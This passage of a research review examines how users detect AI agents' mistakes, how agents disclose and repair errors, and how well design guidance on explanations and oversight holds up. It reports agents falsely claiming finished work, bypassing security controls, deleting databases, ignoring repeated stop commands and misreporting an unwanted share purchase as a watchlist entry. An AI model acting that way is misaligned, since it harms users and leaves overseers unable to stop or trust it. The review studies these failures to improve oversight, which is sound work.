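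A clear error report could separate these cases by stating the cause and the chance of a repeat. It also needn't make the traveller distrust everything the agent does. If all the errors come from dates written as numbers, and half of the traveller's bookings include such dates, they can check only those bookings. They would catch as many errors as if they checked every booking, in half the time.

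An apology can be worth making even when trust shouldn't recover. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* points out that a breach of trust causes negative emotions and lowers expectations, and that repair has to address both. In the study of robots' facial and audio expressions, people felt better about the interaction afterwards, but their beliefs about the robot's reliability only partly recovered. The researchers treat this as incomplete repair, but if the robot is likely to fail again, this outcome is close to what a designer should want, because the user is less upset but still careful.

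Researchers could test whether a message improves calibration by giving everyone an agent that makes the same first mistake, fixing the fault for half of them, and varying the message. They would then count how many right and wrong outputs people accepted. A good error report should make people rely more on the repaired agent than on the faulty one, while a bare apology would affect reliance on both equally until the next mistake.

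The agent often won't know whether it has fixed the fault, and then it should say so instead of promising that the mistake won't happen again. If it has changed something, it can describe the change in a way the user can check. For example, it could say that it will now ask about any date that could be read in two ways. If the next invitation has such a date and the agent books the trip without asking, the traveller will know that the fix didn't work.

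## Do users notice agents' mistakes, and do agents report them?

Someone has to detect an error before anyone can report it, repair it or apologise for it. Suppose a user notices 40% of an agent's mistakes and the agent reports 30% of them. If the two are independent, 42% of the mistakes are neither noticed nor reported (0.6 × 0.7). The real share could well be higher, because an agent that wrongly says a task is finished fails to report its mistake and also gives the user a reason not to look for it.

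### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, searched for such failures in users' own reports. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, they collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about coding tools, AI agents and language models. They looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, such as changing files outside the task, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

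The researchers first listed failure types from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed. The final list, MANDATE, has 23 types in seven groups. A language model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress (15.4%) |
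| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| False accounts | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | Does work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (only one type) |
| Gaming the task | 1.9% | (only one type) |

The other false accounts are about the state of files or services (3.2%), the tools the agent has (3.1%) and what a source contains (0.8%). Some types in other groups can also leave the user with a wrong report, such as when an agent rates its own work too favourably or stops early and says it has finished.

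In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues based on real posts, a user asks a coding agent to create a file and replace a paragraph in three others. The agent reports success, but the new file is empty and the other three haven't changed. The user then rechecks every other success message from that session. One false report can therefore do much more harm than the failed work alone, because the user can no longer rely on the true reports.

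About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but this isn't the rate at which agents fail. Reddit users choose what to post, and these communities consist largely of programmers. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a validation sample. Most importantly for detection, users can only complain about failures they noticed.

Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions and that users gave them longer tasks.

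### Which failures users think they would notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who often used agents, most of them software engineers or researchers. When asked to recall something that had gone wrong, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Each participant then read descriptions and scenarios for five of the 23 types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. At least one person had experienced each type. A company that only asks users what went wrong will therefore miss many failures. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

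Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it was to notice. They tended to rate the more serious types as less easy to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). The serious types that were hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a drastic step without asking, and reporting actions that never happened.

Part of this correlation may come from mixing ratings of real and imagined failures. On the five-point scales, people who had only imagined a failure but found it plausible rated it 0.60 points more severe and 0.48 points less noticeable than people who had experienced it. Rare types of failure would therefore look more severe and harder to notice because more of their ratings came from people who had only imagined them. But average severity varied by more than two points between types, so this can't explain the whole pattern.

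The link between experience and noticeability is also ambiguous. People may learn to recognise a failure after seeing it once. But people can only report failures they noticed. Someone who never found out that their agent had disabled a security check would say they had never experienced this. The ratings from people who reported experience therefore probably make failures look easier to catch than they are.

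People who had experienced a failure were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again than people who found it plausible but had only imagined it. The failure itself may not be what made them more willing. Anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience wouldn't have qualified for the study, and people may overestimate how strongly they would react to a failure they haven't experienced.

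Users mostly recovered by changing how they worked with the agent. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions (36% of the changes they described). People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority and to check its work by hand after it made a false report. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix, and now reads the agent's changes before saving them instead of trusting its summary. This person called the failure only slightly serious and was still somewhat likely to delegate similar work, so neither answer reflects the extra work the failure caused.

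### How often users question an answer

The survey can't show how often people check an agent's work in practice. In the real chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned fewer than three in ten of the answers they could have questioned. The researchers distinguished checking (asking for evidence or confirmation) from challenging (saying the answer is wrong or offering a correction).

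| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to carrying on | Challenging, relative to carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | +10% | +4% |
| Suggests checking or confirming | +23% | +24% |
| Refuses part of the request | +83% | +109% |
| Sounds confident | −4% (not significant) | +8% |

Users' responses also varied with the kind of task. When users wanted technical help, they tended to check more and challenge less if the answer was uncertain. When they wanted information, a refusal was more likely to precede a challenge than a request for evidence.

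These associations don't show why people questioned an answer. A difficult question could lead the model to hedge and also make the user doubt the answer. But the associations suggest that users may not question false reports of success, because an agent that wrongly announces success usually doesn't hedge, refuse or suggest a check, the cues that tend to go with scrutiny.

Users who wanted to check an answer often had little to check it against. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.3%. The real gap is probably smaller, because about a third of the appeals that a human reviewed were false detections, and the saved transcripts may lack sources that users saw on screen.

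Users questioned answers mainly in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five answers that users could have questioned, users in the top tenth questioned more than 70% of those answers. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but this was mostly because some conversations involved more questioning throughout. Within a single conversation, the estimated effect ranged from about −3 to +8 points, depending on the method. Questioning one answer therefore doesn't seem to make people much more watchful afterwards. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that students who resisted a model's false claims didn't become more sceptical of the model.

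### When users notice but can't stop the agent

Noticing a mistake doesn't help if the user can't do anything about it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, four of which concern what happens after something goes wrong. One incident can count as several kinds. The paper also separates incidents where a person was involved at each step (453) from those where the AI led the work (242).

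| What failed | Person involved at each step | AI led the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed before the error spread | 114 | 38 | An app-building agent reversed a login check, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw |
| There was no time to intervene | 6 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the AI or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 | A telecoms company's bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
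| Nobody could repair the damage | 22 | 20 | A coding agent wiped a drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin |

In another failed intervention, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting emails from her inbox. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

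Wang and colleagues point out that people who regained control often had to act from outside the interaction, through a second device, an administrator or even the police. Rules that users type into a prompt also depend on the agent's cooperation, because the agent weighs them against its other instructions. A stop button that ends the process works without that cooperation. The cases in the paper are mainly failed attempts to stop or correct an AI, so they are less informative about what goes wrong when an agent hands a task to a person.

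The counts describe what journalists and others reported, and Wang and colleagues don't use them to estimate how common each failure is. Even the 152 errors that nobody noticed in time were noticed later, or they wouldn't have been reported. Still, it makes sense that lack of time mattered mostly when the AI led the work. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can reconsider before acting on it, whereas an agent may have acted before the person reads anything.

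### Giving agents a second chance

If users miss many errors, agents need to catch their own. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well they do this. The researchers had ten language models attempt simulated tasks, such as helping a phone company's customers, and picked out 129 mistakes the models made. They saved the conversation and the state of the simulated accounts or files immediately after each mistake, so they could restore that moment repeatedly and let any model continue from it. A model usually inherited another model's mistake, so the test shows more about how agents handle an error in their history than about whether they recognise their own habits.

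In one case, an agent had turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. The software reported success, so nothing looked wrong. Each model continued from this point with four levels of help:

- No help: the conversation simply carried on.
- Notice: the model learned that an earlier action was a mistake.
- Location: it also learned which action, here turning on roaming for that line.
- Repair plan: it also learned what the action had changed, how to undo it if the researchers knew a way, and when to involve the customer.

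Dokme and colleagues then scored several outcomes separately. Correction meant that the line ended up with the right setting. Protected state meant that nothing else had changed that shouldn't have. Disclosure meant that the agent had told the customer about the error, before or after fixing it. Task success meant that the agent passed the original test for the customer's request. For a complete recovery, the agent had to achieve all four, meet the customer's goal, follow company policy and make no false claims. They didn't score disclosure in tasks without a user.

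GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, recovered completely in the roaming case when it had the location of the error. It changed the setting back and then told the customer, which took 14 model calls. With the repair plan, it asked the customer first and took 18 calls.

Most attempts went much worse. Across all its tasks, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely 16% of the time without help and 27% with a plan, and none of the other 11 models did as well. The table shows how six of the models handled the 38 mistakes from telecom and banking tasks, where a language model played the customer. The disclosure rates cover only the 18 of these mistakes that the researchers knew how to fix. "Without a plan" combines the other three levels of help.

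| Model | Corrected, no help | Corrected, with a plan | Complete recovery, with a plan | Told the customer, without a plan | Told the customer, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 9 | 16 | 13 | 74% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2% | 67% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 61% |

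A single score would have hidden these differences. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b usually admitted the error but never fixed it. Llama fixed ten errors but did not meet the customer's goal in any of those cases. Without any help, Qwen passed the original task test in 17 of the 38 cases but left every mistake uncorrected. In a separate set of tasks involving personal apps, 40 of 84 successful attempts left the original error uncorrected, including some duplicate payments. A user who judged these agents only by whether they finished the job would have had no reason to check for uncorrected errors.

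Most models also did little better when they were told that they had made a mistake. Across all 12 models, with 455 attempts at each level of help, corrections in the telecom and banking tasks rose from 9 without help to 11 with a notice of the mistake, 14 with its location and 54 with a plan for fixing it. If users get similar results, telling most of these models that something is wrong, or even where the mistake is, won't be enough. The traveller may also have to explain how to fix the booking.

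Agents also sometimes undid their corrections. In another set of tasks, this happened in 13 of the 84 attempts that corrected the error with a plan. An agent could therefore truthfully report that it has fixed a mistake, then undo the fix a few steps later.

Some mistakes had no complete fix. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. It could cancel the order but not remove it from the records, so Dokme and colleagues classified the error as impossible to correct. Their standard is strict, since most users would probably be satisfied with a cancelled order, but a user who didn't know about the order couldn't ask the agent to cancel it. The researchers had a tested fix for 57 of the 129 mistakes, proved that 15 were impossible to fix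 and didn't know whether the other 57 could be fixed.

These results probably understate what newer models can do. Ten of the 12 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and some are fairly old. In a follow-up with three attempts at each of the 18 fixable telecom mistakes, GPT-5.5 corrected the mistake without help in none of its 54 attempts, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in 27. The disclosure rates are also approximate because a language model judged them and nobody checked its judgements. The judging model found that Qwen told the customer about the error in only one attempt with a plan, yet Qwen made two complete recoveries, which require disclosure.

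### Fixing first or asking first

An agent that detects its own mistake can fix it and then tell the user, or explain the problem and wait for permission to fix it. Dokme and colleagues accept both as complete recoveries. They argue that permission isn't necessary because a correction restores what the user already had, and that asking takes an extra turn. They also counted how many of GPT-6.1-sol's recoveries would pass a stricter rule that required the agent to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before correcting it. The table uses the same 54 attempts as the follow-up.

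| Help | Complete recoveries | Still complete under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 |
| Notice | 27 | 7 |
| Location | 32 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 44 | 43 |

When GPT-6.1-sol was told exactly which action was wrong, it usually fixed the error without asking the customer. When it was given a repair plan, it asked first, as the plan instructed. Asking took longer. In the main test, a complete recovery took a median of 15 model calls with the plan, compared with 11 when the model was given only the error's location. The plan also explained how to make the repair, so the higher success rate with it isn't evidence that asking helped. Because the customer was simulated, the test can't show whether a real customer would have been annoyed by being asked or by not being asked.

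A small study suggests that how much users want an agent to ask first depends on the action. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks and rate each from 1 to 5. When the agent emailed a professor without showing a preview, students' wish for it to ask first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks, such as finding a deadline or planning a schedule. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still wanted a final check.

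The researchers call it delegation regret when someone accepts the quality of an agent's work but wishes it had asked permission first. Quality may have contributed too, because students rated the email task as less successful than the others (3.70, against 4.30 or more). High stakes alone didn't make students want to approve the agent's work. They wanted approval least for the task with the highest stakes, checking which file to hand in for a grade, where the agent only gave advice. The email reached another person and couldn't be taken back, but Pochampally and colleagues can't separate the effects of those two features.

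Students also objected when the agent did not report harmless actions. After the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 were surprised that it had saved a file without telling them. An agent that fixes a mistake before reporting it should therefore still tell the user about the fix.

None of these tasks involved correcting an error, but the same distinction is useful for repairs. Let r be the chance that the user would reject the agent's proposed fix, H the harm if the agent goes ahead anyway, and k the cost of asking, including any damage while the agent waits. The agent should ask first when

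r × H > k

In the Lisbon example, the agent could move the hotel booking for free but needed $90 to change the flight. Suppose the traveller values the time it takes to answer a question at $2. If they have a 5% chance of objecting to the new hotel dates, and value the effort of moving them again at $5, the expected harm is 25 cents, so the agent should move the booking and report it. If they have a 20% chance of preferring to give up the flight rather than pay $90, the expected harm is $18, so the agent should ask. These figures are invented. With roaming on the wrong line, waiting might also add charges, which would raise k and favour fixing first.

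The rule depends on the agent understanding its mistake. In the telecom tasks, gpt-oss-20b never corrected an error with a plan, but in 26% of its attempts it made another change to the account or line that the error had affected. For an agent like that, r is high even for repairs that take little effort, and a clear question at least gives the user a chance to stop it from making things worse.

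## How well does the evidence support current design guidance?

University researchers, Google and Microsoft all offer designers advice on explanations and errors. Much of the advice is sensible, but the research behind it more often measured what people liked, understood or trusted than whether they caught an AI's mistakes.

### Fourteen principles for agents

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of design principles specifically for agents. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched a large computing society's library for papers published since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. They kept 106 of the 216 they found, grouped the findings into themes, and tried the resulting principles on real products before settling on 14.

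This search missed some of the most relevant research. Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing was published within the period, but its title doesn't contain either phrase. The paper's references include neither that experiment nor the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues on explanations and overreliance.

Two of the principles concern when to explain. Agents should make their reasoning and intentions visible, with the amount of detail depending on the task and the user's expertise. They should also respond to users by default rather than intervene unprompted, and keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum. Zhu and colleagues support these principles with studies in which explanations improved people's performance or understanding, and one in which people tolerated non-urgent interruptions poorly. They also cite a music assistant whose proactive guidance made people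 more self-aware but seemed less useful to them. By their descriptions, none of these studies measured how many wrong outputs people accepted.

Three more principles cover what to do when things go wrong.

| Principle | Advice | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Support shared repair | Let the agent and the user share the work of recovering | In one study of chatbot misunderstandings, people preferred that both sides adapt their phrasing |
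| Tailor recovery to failure type | Give priority to preventing costly errors | Different conversational errors affected likability and perceived intelligence differently, and failing to act harmed trust less than acting wrongly |
| Combine cognitive and affective repair | Explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake | An explanation combined with regret worked better than either alone |

Only five papers are listed as key support for these three principles, and one of them is a three-page paper about a collaborative game. The two studies listed for tailoring recovery to the error show that errors have different effects, but as described, neither tested whether different errors need different responses. *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 study by Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, supports tailoring more directly. It compared three kinds of chatbot apology and found that people's preferences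 varied with the error, though it measured only preferences.

In the advice on tailoring, errors that harm trust also count as serious. But an error can harm trust only if someone notices it, so by that standard an overpriced flight that the traveller never questions would matter less than a noticeably clumsy sentence.

Zhu and colleagues also had three evaluators rate nine products on how well they followed the principles, from −2 to +2. ChatGPT scored highest, at 1.14, and the companion app Character.ai lowest, at −0.36. The evaluators could apply the principle on tailoring recovery to only four of the nine, because they had difficulty seeing how a product recovers without deliberately causing a failure. The ratings don't measure whether users rely more appropriately on products that follow the principles.

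Many of the studies involved scripted or rule-based agents. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles should still apply when the technology changes, because they reflect the relationship between people and agents. That seems right for principles such as providing a stop button, but less so for those about how people react to errors. The language models in Jones and colleagues' experiments often argued successfully for their mistakes, which a scripted agent can't do.

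### The older guidance

The four stages in the 2026 principles come from *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, condensed 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research into 18 guidelines. Eight of the guidelines correspond to principles in the 1999 paper by Horvitz, who was also one of the 2019 researchers.

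Guideline 11 from Amershi and colleagues is to give users access to an explanation of why the system did what it did, which they specify means explaining after the fact. Guideline 9 is to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the AI is wrong. They wrote both for products such as playlists, email filters and route planners, where a user can often ignore a bad suggestion. An explanation after the fact is less useful when an agent has already taken an action such as buying a ticket.

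Forty-nine practitioners tested the guidelines on 20 popular products. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it violated one. Guideline 11, on explanations, was among the most often violated, and practitioners rarely thought it irrelevant. This shows they could imagine uses for explanations that the products didn't offer. The test didn't measure whether those explanations would have helped anyone notice an error.

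Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team published its *People + AI Guidebook* in 2019, in the same month as the conference where the Microsoft paper was presented, and updated it in 2021.

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) found that practitioners use the People + AI Guidebook to teach, to communicate between teams and to develop their own guidance.

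Google PAIR's guidebook chapter *Explainability + Trust* recommends explaining in response to the user's actions and giving more detail when the stakes are high. A system that behaves as people expect, like a phone camera adjusting to the light, may not need to explain anything. The guidebook draws partly on dozens of Google's own studies, but their details are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how strong they are.

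Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure* recommends specific error messages and a way for users to continue. When control passes back to the user, they should know the situation, what to do next and how to do it. For errors that neither the user nor the system notices, the chapter says designers should look for them through testing but need not explain them in the interface. This is reasonable for a bad search result, but an agent may detect a week later that it booked the wrong month, and then it needs a way to tell the user.

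Microsoft's newer advice is closer to the evidence on reliance. Its *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) has three goals: give users a realistic idea of what the AI can do, signal when they should verify its work, and make verification easier. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived these goals from problems they had seen in several studies. Microsoft warns that explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and that the mere presence of sources can do the same. It also warns that many remedies for overreliance can backfire, so it tells designers to test these remedies.

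These documents agree on a lot, but they aren't independent. Vorvoreanu worked on both the 2019 guidelines and the 2025 framework, which refers designers to those guidelines. Zhu and colleagues also used the 2019 guidelines to refine their principles. The documents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if separate teams had reached the same conclusions.

### The argument that agents wear out their overseers

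In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make oversight harder. Users have to pursue their own goal while approving actions, judging whether each step is safe and keeping track of the plan. After many approval requests, they stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the task, so they become less able to judge the agent's work.

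Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk if developers train agents on users' approvals. A tired user may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. Training would then reward the agent for such plans, making errors even harder to notice.

The evidence for this decline is mostly indirect. It includes research on older automation, developers' reports of boredom, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and an observational study of doctors who had used AI. These suggest that people can lose skills or attention when they use AI, but they don't show that overseeing an agent causes the loss. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper provides no evidence that it has been demonstrated in a deployed agent.

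Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of measures.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes for review together |
| Behavioural monitoring | A company plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI |
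| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers know the subject and don't benefit from approving the work |

Most of these suit workplaces better than private users. A traveller has no colleague to take over the next shift.

Planted errors are the most useful of these measures for studying reliance, because they show whether people catch mistakes in their real work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people review faster or disagree less over time, but these changes are harder to interpret than a missed planted error, since they could happen simply because the agent has improved.

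However, measuring one person's performance this way takes many planted errors. Suppose someone reviews 200 actions a month and the company plants errors in four of them. If the reviewer misses two, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from 7% to 93%. After five months, ten misses out of 20 would narrow the interval to between 27% and 73%. Planting more errors would give an answer sooner but take up more of the reviewer's time. The company must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to judge employees' performance.

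### Six recommendations and their support

Of the dozens of recommendations in the guidance, six directly address when agents explain themselves and how they handle errors. The evidence supports some of these much better than others.

| Recommendation | Main support | What people did in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Explain on request | Complaints about interruptions, expert opinion | No clear test of waiting for a request |
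| Show the plan first | Trust ratings, many from robots and cars | No overall gain in correct results |
| State uncertainty | Measured reliance | Mixed results that depend on the task |
| Admit errors clearly | Trust ratings and preferences, many from robots | Little direct evidence |
| Offer undo | Expert opinion, older decision aids | More willingness to use an algorithm, no evidence on catching errors |
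| Add friction at high stakes | Measured reliance on single recommendations | Fewer wrong outputs accepted, but no better overall score |

The case for explaining on request rests mainly on people's dislike of interruptions, not on evidence that they ask for explanations when they need them. The button that Buçinca and colleagues tested hid the AI's suggestion as well as its explanation, so it doesn't settle the question. PAIR's advice is more selective. For example, a navigation app could tell someone heading to an airport, without being asked, that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. A traveller who didn't know this would have no reason to ask about it, and once they know, they can see what to check.

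Studies of understanding and trust support showing the plan first, including the driving simulator study in which people trusted a car most when it explained before acting. But in *Plan-Then-Execute*, editing plans didn't significantly improve results overall, and people trusted most of the flawed plans. Professionals may show similar trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) as finding that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

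Stating uncertainty has more direct support, though the results conflict. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on visual puzzles, probabilities seemed to help people recover from more errors than explanations did, but on law school admission questions they seemed to help with fewer. PAIR is accordingly cautious, noting that users may not know what to do differently when a system reports 87% confidence instead of 85.8%, and that misleadingly high confidence can lead people to accept a result blindly.

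Showing an agent's confidence in each step can also mislead users about the whole task. A traveller who sees "97%" beside each of 20 independent steps could easily think the trip is almost certainly correct, though the chance that all 20 steps are correct is only 54%. Naming the doubtful step, such as choosing a date when the request could mean March or June, would help more.

Most of the evidence for clearly admitting errors comes from studies of trust, many of them involving robots. People trusted LeMasurier and colleagues' robot more when it explained its failures, but they never had to decide whether to rely on it. Jones and colleagues measured reliance and found that feedback about past answers changed how often people followed a model. But the researchers gave that feedback, so the study shows the value of learning about errors from a dependable source and doesn't test an agent's own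 reports.

Designing error reports to restore trust could also make them less honest. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's apology could work better than a human's when the failure had a technical or external cause, but worse when the cause was internal. A company trying to recover as much trust as possible would therefore have a reason to blame something external, such as an airline's website, even when its agent was at fault. An accurate account of the cause is more useful, particularly if it reveals a pattern in the agent's errors. In a collaborative game that Zhu and colleagues also cite, people relied more appropriately on an agent with predictable errors, which they could learn to work around.

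An undo option is so obviously useful that few people seem to have tested it. The best behavioural evidence comes from Dietvorst and colleagues (2016), who found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts. This gives reason to expect that undo would increase use, but not that it would make people more careful. It could even make them check less, because a mistake seems less serious if they can reverse it.

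In the earlier example, an agent makes a $100 mistake in 15% of bookings, and a $5 check that catches 80% of these mistakes saves an average of $12 per booking. If undo reduced the cost of every mistake to $10, checking would save only $1.20, and the traveller would be right to stop. But undo works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If travellers notice half of the mistakes in time, the average mistake still costs $55 and checking saves $6.60, so it remains worthwhile. These figures are invented, but a designer who adds an undo button could easily encourage travellers to stop checking when they shouldn't.

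Friction has the best evidence that it helps people catch errors. It reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and in Srinivasan and Thomason's, a pause after the recommendation did the same for people with high trust. The evidence for using friction only when the stakes are high is weaker, because Buçinca and colleagues didn't vary how serious a mistake would be. Both experiments were also short, so they can't show whether people would still stop and think after many confirmations, which is a good reason to use friction sparingly.

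### Where the recommendations conflict

Current design guidance conflicts on when agents should interrupt users. Zhu and colleagues recommend minimising non-urgent interruptions, while Microsoft recommends that products signal when users should verify something. An agent could interrupt only for urgent problems, but it would have to detect which problems are urgent. An agent that has misread a date, for example, has no basis for flagging the booking.

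Two of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would ease this conflict. Software can check some things automatically, such as whether the flight matches the date in the traveller's calendar. The agent can also group related actions so that the user reviews the flight, the hotel and the dates together. But if the actions can't be undone, the user has to review them before the agent pays, and users can miss an error in a long list as easily as in a long trace.

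User satisfaction is also a poor guide to how well users detect errors. To test whether showing the AI's confidence helps, PAIR suggests asking people how much they trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with its explanation. Relying on their answers can lead a team to choose the wrong design, and probably would have in the studies by Buçinca and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI* design guidance has the same problem. Although it mentions appropriate trust, its stated "ultimate goal" is for every interaction to build trust. But an honest report of a recurring fault should lower trust. Amershi and colleagues had dropped "build trust" from their list in 2019 because it was too vague to design for.

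The overreliance framework suggests measuring accuracy and time as well as satisfaction. This is better than measuring satisfaction alone, but overall accuracy can rise while people accept more errors, as it did in the car-price experiment. So designers also need to include wrong outputs in their tests and count how many people accept them.

### Will people abandon an agent that makes them check?

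Designers can reply that an agent can't help anyone who has stopped using it. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) describes an experienced user who closes the tab because every step needs approval, and recommends letting users set how much an agent does on its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern, that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work without supervision.

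This concern is plausible, but neither source gives figures on how many people leave. Overreliance could drive people away too. Microsoft lists product abandonment as a possible effect of overreliance, and PAIR suggests that people who know a prediction could be wrong may use a product more in the long run because it disappoints them less. These predictions also come without figures, but early studies of algorithm aversion found that people often gave up on a model after seeing its mistakes, which gives them some support.

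Even if friction drives people away, its effect on errors depends on what they use instead. In an invented example, 1,000 people each give an agent one task, and the agent makes a serious error in 10% of the tasks. Without friction, people accept 70% of these errors. With friction, those who stay accept 40%, but 300 people switch to a rival agent that has no friction.

| Design | Errors accepted by people who stay | Errors accepted by people who leave | Total |
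|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 70 | – | 70 |
| Friction, equally accurate rival | 28 | 21 | 49 |
| Friction, rival with twice as many errors | 28 | 42 | 70 |

If the rival is equally accurate, friction prevents 21 accepted errors even though nearly a third of the users leave. The benefit disappears only if the rival makes twice as many errors. The company loses 300 customers in both cases, so it may have a strong reason to remove friction that is good for users overall. The table leaves out the time spent checking, which is a drawback for users who stay.

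Letting users choose how much friction they face would keep some of them from leaving, but the people who most need it may be the first to turn it off. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company could let users turn off most confirmations but still require them for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.
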